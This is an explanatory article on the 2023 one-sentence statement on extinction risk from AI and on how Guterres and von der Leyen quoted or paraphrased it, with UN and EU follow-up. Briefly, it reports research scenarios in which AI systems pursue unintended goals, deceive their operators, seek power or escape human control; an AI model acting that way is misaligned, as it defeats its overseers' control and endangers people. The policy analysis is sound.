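# How heads of government and international officials cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI

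## The statement of 30 May 2023: what it says, who signed it and what it leaves out

The Statement on AI Risk is a 22-word sentence about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on the dangers of AI, published it on 30 May 2023 with more than 350 signatures. The Center announced it in an *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and the name "the extinction statement" distinguishes it from the many other documents about AI risk.

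AI had only recently become a subject for heads of government. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT six months before the statement, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published an open letter (the pause letter) asking for a six-month halt to training the largest models. Between June and October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres paraphrased the extinction statement, while European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, British Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted it word for word. Its 22 words commit a signer to rather little, which limits how much support these leaders could draw from it.

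### The wording

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The main verb is "should be", so a signer takes a position on priorities and makes no forecast. But the phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that some such risk exists. The usual test for a presupposition is whether it survives when the sentence is negated, and this one does. Someone who replies that mitigating the risk should *not* be a global priority has still granted that there is something to mitigate. Anyone who wants to deny the risk itself has to object to the phrase.

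The sentence contains no estimate of how large the risk is. The Center also announced the statement on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Under that post, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, one reader complained that the wording was "just short of actually acknowledging nontrivial probability". The wording does stop short of that, although a person who put the chance at one in a trillion would have little reason to want reducing the risk to be a global priority.

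The signers' estimates of the risk were far apart. Another reader in the same discussion mentioned that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and signer then working on safety at OpenAI, had just given a figure of 2%. David Krueger, the AI researcher who had the idea for the statement, thinks extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Both men could readily sign, because even the low estimate is enough to make the risk a priority for anyone who accepts expected-value arithmetic. With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of everyone's death equals 160 million expected deaths (0.02 × 8 billion).

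Later readers stretched "alongside" more than any other word in the statement. It puts AI on a list with pandemics and nuclear war without ranking them, so somebody who thinks nuclear war is ten times as urgent can sign. The Center itself went further in its press release that day. The headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, called for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. In the New York Times, the opening sentence of *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose 2023) described a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The signatories had signed neither comparison, though some would have wanted a stronger one. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger 2026), for example, drops "alongside" altogether.

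The Alignment Forum reader who wanted the statement to give a probability also objected to the word "alongside", arguing that nuclear war cannot cause extinction and so belongs in a different class. Whether nuclear war could cause extinction is disputed, but the statement does not depend on the answer, because it refers to "societal-scale risks", a class wide enough to include disasters that most people survive.

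The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle pointed out the same day, in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that the statement also did not say what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so. It gives no timeframe either, and its wording is broad. "From AI" covers a terrorist who gets help from a chatbot as well as a system that escapes human control. "Mitigating" means reducing, which could involve a research budget, a licensing regime, a treaty or an outright ban. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most famous scientists on the 2023 list, later joined a call for a specific remedy, a prohibition on "superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*.

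### Extinction, existential risk and scenarios

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk is broader and also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes existential risks as "catastrophes from which humanity would be unable to recover". It gives extinction as the most obvious example and also includes a permanent dystopian society, in which people go on living.

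Journalists and officials tend to treat "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as synonyms. Roose's opening sentence already used "existential threat" where the signatories had written "extinction". That swap is logically harmless, because existential risk includes extinction and so is at least as large. The reverse swap adds a claim the experts did not make, as when an official reads a warning about a permanent loss of human control and tells an audience that experts have warned of extinction.

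The extinction statement contains no scenario, meaning an account of how an outcome would come about, with causes, steps and usually a time. A scenario might begin with an AI system helping a cult to design a virus, which then spreads before anyone has a vaccine. The omission makes the statement an unusual warning, because forecasts of climate change or of a pandemic normally include the mechanism.

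### How the sentence came about

In April 2023, Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, published a comment piece in New Scientist, *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023). It described the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether everyone on Earth might die because of AI, and asked why more experts were not weighing in. Krueger gave his own answer in February 2026, when he told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that extinction from AI was "considered a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. "I initiated a statement", he said of 2023. His idea was to use one sentence instead of a letter, so that more people could agree to it. The Center for AI Safety wrote the text and hosted it.

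According to Roose, the draft went first to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. It then reached several large AI companies, where some employees also signed.

Hendrycks gave Roose two reasons for keeping the statement so short. The Center wanted to unite people who shared a general concern about powerful AI but disagreed about which risks were serious and what to do about them. It also wanted to avoid "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long menu "dilutes the message". These reasons largely explain what the text leaves out, since naming any cause or remedy would have given somebody a reason not to sign.

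The Center's page introduced the statement with a 78-word preamble, more than three times as long as the statement itself. In it, the Center wrote that people could find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks", and that it hoped to remove this obstacle. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. In its technical sense, the term means that everybody in a group knows a fact, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Private worry does not produce common knowledge, because a hundred researchers may each be worried and each believe that the other ninety-nine would laugh. A public list of names quickly corrects that belief, since every reader can see it and can see that colleagues are reading it too.

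Hendrycks told Roose there was a misconception, even among AI researchers, that there were only "a handful of doomers", when many people would express concern in private. He said the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. In its post on the Alignment Forum, the Center hoped to bring extinction from AI further inside the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without losing their standing. A list of signatories could serve these purposes without an argument about AI.

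The Center verified each signatory by email or through personal contact, which was slower than some supporters liked. One complained on the Alignment Forum that the Center had published no new signatures since at least the day before the launch. This supporter argued that a researcher who had been keeping quiet would find it more useful to learn which colleagues at the same university had signed than to see Hinton's name.

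DW reported that the Center timed publication to coincide with a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians and technology executives expected to discuss regulating AI.

### The signatories

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, so the warning came partly from the people in charge of building the technology. Critics soon asked what their companies stood to gain from it. Hinton and Bengio, who headed the list, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that nobody in Meta's leadership had signed. A later copy of the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists two Meta employees,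 a research scientist and a director of marketing science.

A week after the statement's launch, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University both signed.

Several signatories had spent their careers on the dangers that the statement compares with AI. Stephen Luby is a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, Allison Macfarlane once chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Andy Weber had been the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. Specialists like these have some reason to resent the addition of another global priority. A few signatories cannot speak for their whole professions, but their support makes it seem less presumptuous for computer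 scientists to place AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The signatories also held a wide range of opinions. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, signed the statement after declining to sign the pause letter. Scott Worley noted this with approval in a blog post also called *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). Altman signed too, though he and Yudkowsky agree on very little about what to do next.

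Some of the signatories held public office or had once held it:

| Signatory | Position |
|---|---|
| Kersti Kaljulaid | former President of Estonia |
| Baburam Bhattarai | former Prime Minister of Nepal |
| Ted Lieu | sitting member of the US House of Representatives |
| Audrey Tang | Taiwan's digital minister at the time |
| Angela Kane | former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs |
| Luis Videgaray | former government minister in Mexico |
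| Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron | members of the British House of Lords |

The Center named Kaljulaid in its press release on the first day. Others may have signed later, because the list stayed open.

Guterres, von der Leyen, Dowden and Sunak cited the statement but did not sign it. A signer endorses the statement personally and does not commit a government to it; Kaljulaid and Bhattarai, who signed, had already left office. An official who cites it reports that certain experts hold this view, usually in a speech with another purpose, such as announcing a new institution or defending a law. The official may share the experts' view or may simply find it useful. Citations range from verbatim quotation to paraphrase to allusion, which mentions only that experts have issued a warning.

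In *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the 22-word statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in Britain and the United States. It offered three pieces of evidence: a comment by Sunak on Twitter, the White House press secretary's answer to a reporter's question about the statement, and von der Leyen's quotation, which comes from neither country. These establish that leaders or their staff had noticed the statement. Showing that it changed anyone's thinking would require a different kind of evidence, such as a decision that came out differently because of it.

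### The scenarios the Center published elsewhere

Shortly before the statement's launch, DW reported, the Center published a discussion of how Bengio thought an AI system could come to threaten humanity. He described four ways: a malicious person gives the system a harmful goal; its designers specify a goal badly; the system adopts harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless goal; or competition among AI systems favours the selfish ones, much as natural selection does among animals. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks also emailed the American broadcaster CBS a list of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including bioweapons.

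*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* followed in June. It is a long paper for a general audience, with fictional stories to illustrate the dangers. Hendrycks and his co-authors sort those dangers into four groups by cause. People may use AI to do harm on purpose. Companies and armies may race each other into deploying unsafe systems. Organisations may have accidents, as happened at Chernobyl and with the space shuttle Challenger, or let a dangerous system leak. The systems themselves may pursue goals that nobody intended, deceive their operators and seek power.

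The bioterrorism scenario described by Hendrycks and colleagues is much more specific than the one-sentence statement. They cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and access needed to create new pathogens. The price of gene synthesis, which lets a laboratory make genetic material to order, halves roughly every 15 months. They assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people who could make one, so if AI assistants give ten or a hundred times as many people the necessary skill, the danger grows by the same factor. A critic can challenge each step. The proportionality, for example, holds only if the newly skilled are as likely as the current 30,000 to want a pandemic and to succeed in causing one.

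In its newsletter a week after the launch, the Center also backed legal liability for AI developers and giving people the power to override AI decisions. The AI Now Institute, a research group better known for its work on present-day harms, had proposed both.

The omissions were therefore deliberate, and they drew an objection within days. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI wrote that a statement in such terms was bound to cause alarm and that its authors should "be more specific and clarify their concerns". The request was reasonable, and the Center more or less met it in June. Meeting it in the statement itself would have been much harder, because the signatories would have had to agree on the details. Even Hendrycks and his two co-authors, all working at the Center, say that some of the catastrophes they describe are likelier than others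 and that some are "mutually incompatible with each other".

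## António Guterres, June to September 2023: a paraphrase at the United Nations

On 12 June 2023, thirteen days after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, UN Secretary-General António Guterres paraphrased it at a press briefing in New York. He was launching a policy brief on disinformation and hate speech online. Most of the press briefing, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, is about social media companies, their advertisers and the protection of journalists.

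Guterres spoke about AI first. He said that alarm bells over generative AI, which produces text and images on request, were "deafening", and loudest from the developers who had designed it. He said these scientists and experts had called on the world to act, declaring AI "an existential threat to humanity" and putting it "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". Guterres said that "we must take those warnings seriously", and promised solutions through three UN initiatives then in preparation, including a Global Digital Compact.

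He then said that the arrival of generative AI "must not distract us" from the harm older digital technology was causing. He said online hate and lies were fuelling conflict, threatening democracy and undermining public health, and he repeatedly ended sentences with the word "now". The rest of his opening remarks described a voluntary code of conduct under which platforms would, for example, stop putting engagement ahead of privacy and safety and give researchers access to their data. Very little in the code bears on extinction, except perhaps a line asking that all AI applications be "safe, secure, responsible and ethical".

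The Center for AI Safety had raised the same two concerns in the opposite order. In its press release, it said that addressing the harms AI was already causing was crucial, and then asked for foresight about more advanced systems. Guterres started with the distant danger and used it to introduce the present one. Both wanted attention paid to both problems, but the main message of Guterres's UN briefing was about disinformation.

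### From "alongside" to "on a par"

The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Within about two weeks, paraphrases by different people had turned this into a claim by UN Secretary-General António Guterres that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war.

The Center itself was the first to change the comparison, in its headline on the day of publication about a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which left out pandemics. Within hours, reporters were writing "on par", as in The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. Fortune (2023) kept pandemics in the comparison, writing "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". Roose had used almost the same phrase in the New York Times. Guterres's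 "on a par" is closer to the newspapers' wording than to anything the Center wrote, which suggests that whoever drafted his remarks had been reading the coverage, but this is only a guess because the expression is common.

Guterres's phrase "on a par" compares the size of the dangers from AI and nuclear war, whereas the statement's "alongside" does not rank them. He did not specify whether he meant their probability, the number of deaths, or some product of the two. A nuclear war might be more likely than extinction from AI and still leave most people alive, so the dangers might not be equal by any of these measures. The signatories, whose own estimates of the risk differed enormously, had never tried to specify a measure either.

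Guterres also changed the verb, saying that the experts were "declaring" AI to be an existential threat. The statement had only presupposed this. Many signatories would have agreed that AI was such a threat, but one who put the chance of extinction at 2% might well have preferred the word "risk".

Guterres also made a less obvious change to which AI the warning was about. The Center had written in its press release about "advanced, future AI systems", but Guterres attached the alarm to generative AI, "the latest form", which people were already using. At least one prominent signatory, Sam Altman, would have objected. Eight days before the statement, he and two colleagues had written in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the risks of current systems seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. They were worried about superintelligence, meaning future systems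 far more capable than any that existed.

Finally, two news reports presented the comparison as Guterres's own and mentioned the experts only later. The Oman Observer's headline, *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023), attributed the claim to him with the words "says UN chief", and the article didn't mention that he was citing experts until its second sentence. The National opened by reporting that AI posed a threat on a par with nuclear war, as Guterres had "warned on Monday". Further down, it quoted his full sentence, including the reference to scientists and experts.

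Guterres had never said in his own voice that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war. He had asked people to take the warning seriously, which is a kind of endorsement, so it is understandable that editors shortened it. But the shortened version gave the claim considerably more authority. A few hundred people had signed a sentence about priorities, and these newspapers told their readers that the UN Secretary-General considered AI as dangerous as nuclear war.

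### Whether Guterres meant the extinction statement

Guterres named no document, so the evidence linking his remarks to the extinction statement is circumstantial, though good. In one of the first questions, Edith Lederer of the Associated Press mentioned "this letter signed by 350 of the top scientists, including its makers". The Center had published the statement with just over 350 signatures. Guterres did not correct her when he answered. The National also connected his remarks to the statement and quoted most of it.

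The other possible sources match Guterres's words poorly. The pause letter had more than 1,000 signatures, but most of the field's influential leaders had not signed it, as The Spokesman-Review pointed out, whereas Guterres said the alarm was loudest among the developers. An OpenAI blog post had mentioned existential risk and nuclear energy together, but it used nuclear energy as an example of a technology that needs careful management, and a post by one company hardly matches his description of "scientists and experts" calling on the world to act. He may have had several warnings in mind, but the comparison with nuclear war almost certainly came from the extinction statement, directly or through the press.

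Guterres did not name the statement, so listeners could not look up the sentence and notice the word "alongside". Quoting it verbatim would have taken about as many words as the paraphrase and avoided most of the changes described above.

### Human agency

James Bays of Al Jazeera reminded Guterres that he had quoted experts who rated the risk from AI as high as that of nuclear war, added that others expected AI to cure cancer, and asked for his own assessment.

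Guterres said that AI offered immense opportunities in health, education and the environment. He said the serious problem was "the possible removal of human agency, and that for me is the central question". By human agency he meant that people, not machines, make the decisions that matter. Answering another reporter, he gave the example of weapons that can kill without a human choosing the target, which he had long wanted governments to prohibit.

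This is a different worry from extinction, though the two overlap. A society that let software decide who gets a loan, who goes to prison and which building to bomb could lose a great deal of human agency without going extinct. If the loss were permanent and drastic enough, it would count as an existential catastrophe in the wide sense. It could also lead to extinction, since the Center's own researchers describe a powerful system that nobody can stop as one route to it. Guterres came close to describing that route when he said that AI must not become "a monster that nobody will be able to control", though he did not say what the monster might do.

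In the same answer he repeated that talk of future catastrophe should not distract from people dying and losing their privacy today. His position was fairly consistent throughout the hour. He accepted the experts' warning as testimony, had his own worries about control, and wanted to spend most of the time discussing social media.

Another reporter asked Guterres whether he supported a pause in AI development, as the pause letter had demanded. He called it "an interesting idea" but doubted that it would solve the problem, because after some pauses "everything goes on the same".

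### An agency like the IAEA

Lederer had asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together on AI that September. Guterres declined to compete with a summit the United Kingdom had already announced (held at Bletchley Park in November), and said any summit needed "serious work" beforehand. He promised a scientific advisory board within days, with two outside AI experts among its members, and a high-level advisory body on AI after the September meetings. He also said he would be favourable to a new AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

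The IAEA, founded in Vienna in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It had 176 member states, according to the Port Stephens Examiner. Guterres liked that it was "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He stressed twice that only member states, not the UN Secretariat, could create such an agency.

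Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) attributed the idea to some AI executives. OpenAI had published it three weeks earlier under the names of Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin by adopting some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them.

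Guterres could also have heard the idea from OpenAI. When Pamela Falk of CBS News mentioned OpenAI's proposal in a question, he replied that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently attended a meeting of his Senior Management Group with several other experts. He did not say that Altman had raised the IAEA there. The comparison had already appeared in newspapers by then, and Guterres said only that "several sectors" had discussed it.

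The agency OpenAI proposed would have had authority over almost nothing Guterres discussed at that morning's briefing. Altman and his co-authors wrote that it should concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". They also wanted companies and open-source projects to be allowed to build models below the threshold without licences or audits. Guterres voiced his support for an agency at the launch of a policy on what people may spread online, after saying that present harms must not take second place.

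Guterres seems to have been unsure what developers meant when they called for regulation. He told Falk that those in the front line of AI development were the first to say regulation was needed, and added that "it's not clear what exactly some of them mean". In The Spokesman-Review's report, sceptics were harsher, saying, without naming anyone, that companies can get ahead of rules on short-term risks by talking up the long-term ones. Tim Wu, a former White House adviser on technology, disliked the nuclear comparison because he thought AI already had clear harms but was not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology".

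### The warning shrinks: the Security Council and the General Assembly

On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, at the invitation of the United Kingdom. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the developers' warning in a milder form, saying that the creators of generative AI had themselves warned that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead". This version did not mention nuclear war. He now described the risks as "potentially" existential and placed them in the future, which is closer to what the signatories had said.

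In other respects the speech went further than the June briefing. Guterres mentioned specific dangers: terrorists and states using AI to kill on a large scale, malfunctioning systems, and the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology, which he found "deeply alarming". He also added his own argument that the UN Charter's emphasis on protecting succeeding generations gave the organisation a mandate to bring everyone together to mitigate long-term global risks, and that "AI poses just such a risk". This is a generous reading of the Charter, which refers to saving succeeding generations from "the scourge of war". But it allowed him to present the long-term danger as a reason for the UN in particular to govern AI.

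Yi Zeng, one of the statement's Chinese signatories, told the Council that day that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, because people had no protection yet against the way AI exploits "human weakness". His remark appears in the United Nations' summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, along with a briefing by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that a system that improves understanding of biology can also help build biological weapons. The summary's account of Guterres's speech mentions bias, surveillance and disinformation but omits his sentence on existential risks.

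Guterres again welcomed the idea of a new UN body, and this time he named three models: the IAEA, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published science but has no regulatory power. A government could support the general idea without having decided whether the new body should carry out inspections, set standards or assess research.

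The speech also contains a good case against the IAEA model. Guterres said that powerful AI models were already widely available, that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace", and that private companies led the field. Nuclear inspectors depend on being able to count and weigh what they are looking for. OpenAI proposed tracking computing power and energy use instead. This should work fairly well for finding a large training run, which needs a big data centre, but much less well for finding copies of the model after training.

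By September, Guterres's paraphrase of the experts' warning was weaker still. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's address to the General Assembly*, opened the annual debate of world leaders on 19 September, where Oliver Dowden also spoke about AI. He gave the AI passage in Spanish. The UN's English text reads: "Even some of those who developed generative AI are calling for greater regulation." In June he had said that the developers declared a threat to humanity, and in July that they warned of existential risks. The September sentence mentions only their call for regulation, which a person might support because of copyright or fraud.

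The setting partly explains why Guterres scaled back his account of the experts' view. The speech also covered Ukraine, Sudan, debt, and the floods in Libya that had killed thousands of people nine days earlier. He called the overheating planet "the most immediate threat to our future", and the only extinction he mentioned was that of animal and plant species. He still warned about AI on his own authority, listing "disruptive technologies" among the world's existential threats and saying that generative AI might lead "into more danger than we can control". Straight after describing the experts' view, he turned to present dangers, as he had in June, and said that many of the dangers of digital technology "are not looming. They are here."

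### What became of the proposals

Guterres got his advisory body, the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. At the British summit on 2 November 2023, he described its membership as "truly universal" and said its work would feed into the Global Digital Compact, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023). The body published its final proposals on 19 September 2024. World leaders adopted the Compact at the General Assembly that month as part of a broader Pact for the Future, as The Star (2024) reported from Kenya.

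Two permanent arrangements followed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence on how AI affects economies and societies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting open to every country. The Panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, whose name was near the top of the list of signatories to the extinction statement. Guterres introduced them to reporters on 1 July 2026, when the Panel released its preliminary report, and told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The first full session of the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July.

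The Panel resembles the IPCC. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect systems, demand audits or restrict deployment, which were powers OpenAI described in 2023. In Geneva, Guterres was still asking for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" in the most advanced systems, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Only the member states could create an IAEA for AI, and they had not done so three years after he spoke favourably of the idea.

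There is little evidence that these bodies were consequences of the extinction statement. Guterres announced the advisory body in reply to a question about the letter with 350 signatures, but the Oman Observer reported that the UN was already working on such a body, and that the sudden spread of apps like ChatGPT had made its plans more urgent. The Global Digital Compact was also under way before the briefing. When Guterres recounted the history in Geneva, he began with a speech he gave in 2017, when only two other leaders at the General Assembly had mentioned AI. He then went through the advisory body, the Compact and the Panel, and did not mention the warnings of 2023. The statement may have added force to these existing plans by making it easier to get governments interested.

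### Guterres on existential threats in 2025 and 2026

In the June 2023 briefing, Guterres spoke of an "existential threat" but did not use the word "extinction". He used no stronger language in his main speeches on AI afterwards. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, he insisted that decisions on nuclear weapons "must rest with humans – not machines", as UN News (2025) reported. The United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General* attributes talk of an "existential threat to humanity" to the debate's speakers in general, who were referring to the misuse of AI and its use in weapons.

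His Geneva address of July 2026 is more revealing, because by then he had the Panel's scientific report. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a summary by the UN's information centre for Western Europe, says the Panel had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", whether by itself or in the hands of malicious people. Guterres told the delegates that the science carried three warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the erosion of truth, but he did not list catastrophic harm. He did say, when discussing speed, that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", and later that people now alive might be the last who could decide how "humanity and machines coexist". These warnings about a permanent loss of control concern existential risk in the broad sense, but his specific new proposals were about child safety, money for developing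 countries and the environmental footprint of data centres. Later that month in Shanghai, he called AI humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and possibly "one of its greatest risks", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

Guterres was blunter on 16 September 2026, when he told reporters that the world could not afford to ignore concerns raised "especially by those on the front lines of the development of AI" (Slodkowski, *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*, 2026). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had already spoken of an "existential risk to humanity" (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had then resigned, partly because AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and President Trump had argued that existing safeguards were sufficient.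 Guterres had also relied on the people "in the front line" in June 2023, and in both years he passed on their alarm without repeating their claim that everyone might die.

It is unclear how far Guterres went when speaking for himself that day, because two Russian state outlets reported his remarks differently. In Sputnik's *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), losing control of AI is already an existential threat. In RIA Novosti's *Генсек ООН предупредил, чем может обернуться потеря контроля над ИИ* (2026), it "may become" one. RIA Novosti's version is probably more reliable, because it is closer to how Guterres usually talks and because Sputnik gave the researcher who resigned a different surname from the one Reuters reported. In both versions he is worried about control of AI, as he was when Bays asked for his own view in June 2023.

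## Ursula von der Leyen, 13 September 2023: a full quotation in the State of the Union address

Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement word for word in her State of the Union address in Strasbourg on 13 September 2023, six days before Guterres spoke to the General Assembly. In this annual speech, the President of the European Commission reviews the past year before the European Parliament and sets out priorities for the next. Members listen for new bills because the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all its laws. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the speech began with a 2010 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission, and the EU treaties do not require it.

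This was her last State of the Union address before the European elections of June 2024, and AI was a small part of it. She also announced an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars, defended her climate policy and argued for admitting Ukraine to the EU.

### The AI passage

In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) introduced AI as the next technology that Europe should lead in regulating, before she mentioned any danger from it. She said Europe had become "the global pioneer of citizen's rights in the digital world", thanks to two recent laws on online platforms, and that the same should be true for AI.

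Von der Leyen spent one sentence on the benefits of AI, saying it would improve healthcare, boost productivity and address climate change. She then told members not to underestimate "the very real threats", and said that hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts had recently issued a warning. She quoted all 22 words of the *Statement on AI Risk* but did not name the Center for AI Safety or any signatory.

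Von der Leyen quoted the whole sentence, so she kept its wording, which places AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without claiming that the dangers are equal. She introduced the quotation with her own reference to "very real threats", and extinction was the only threat she went on to mention, so the natural reading is that she considered the risk of extinction real. That is a stronger endorsement than Guterres gave in June, when he asked people to take the warning seriously. It is still vague, since a risk can be real and very small. Margrethe Vestager, who oversaw digital policy in the same Commission, had given extinction much less weight that June.

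After the quotation, von der Leyen described AI as accessible, powerful and adaptable to civilian and military uses, and said it was moving "faster than even its developers anticipated". She concluded that there was "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly", a point that was not in the signatories' statement. She seems to have reasoned that if AI advances quickly and laws take years, the rules may arrive too late to influence how companies build it. By then, the EU had been discussing its own AI bill for almost two and a half years. She did not say how long the opportunity would last or what would end it.

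She did not use the word "extinction" again.

### Guardrails, governance and guiding innovation

Von der Leyen wanted Europe and its partners to lead on "a new global framework for AI" with three pillars, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

On guardrails, von der Leyen asked the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance* that the two institutions' next negotiating session was due on 2 October.

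The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement and 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as the scoring of citizens by public authorities, and set strict requirements for others, such as choosing whom to hire or who gets a loan. It was aimed mainly at preventing discrimination, unsafe products and violations of fundamental rights. A general-purpose model that could help somebody make a virus, or that might escape its developers' control, fitted poorly into a law organised this way.

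By September 2023 the bill had come somewhat closer to addressing the signatories' concerns. The Parliament had voted in June to add duties for companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. But its committees had approved that change on 11 May, almost three weeks before the Center published the statement, so the statement cannot have prompted it.

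On governance, von der Leyen proposed a body like the IPCC to assess AI's risks and its benefits for humanity. Governments are the members of the IPCC and scientists write its reports, but she also wanted technology companies "around the table". Including them could help, because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but they would also be helping to judge their own products. France and Canada had already proposed an IPCC for AI in 2018.

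This proposal follows from the quotation more closely than anything else in the speech. Hundreds of experts had agreed that a risk deserved priority without agreeing on its size or causes, so a panel that weighs the evidence is a sensible response. The UN's 40-member scientific panel, set up two years later, is fairly close to what she described.

On guiding innovation, she announced that the EU would let AI start-ups use its supercomputers to train their models. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said after the speech that access would cut training time "from months or years to days or weeks", according to Mangin. Von der Leyen also said that Europe had three of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. The TOP500 list of June 2023, the usual ranking, had two European machines in the top five, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.

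The supercomputer offer is hard to connect with the sentence she had just quoted. She had said that AI was moving faster than its developers expected and that time to guide it was running out, and then she announced a measure to make training faster. One could argue that the start-ups were far behind the companies whose models worried the signatories, and that firms using public machines are easier to supervise. She made neither argument, and instead presented the offer as a way to capitalise on Europe's lead in supercomputing, an industrial policy reason that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction.

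She also praised the voluntary rules on safety, security and trust that seven large companies had accepted in the United States that summer, and promised to get companies to follow the AI Act's principles before it became binding. In May, a week before the statement appeared, Breton had announced a plan for a pact to that effect. More than 100 companies signed the pact in September 2024.

### The same appeal without extinction

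Three days before her Strasbourg address, von der Leyen had made much the same case to G20 leaders. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she said that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted governments to regulate it. She asked for a new global framework to protect against "systemic societal risks", and for a body similar to the IPCC. She did not quote the extinction-risk statement or mention extinction.

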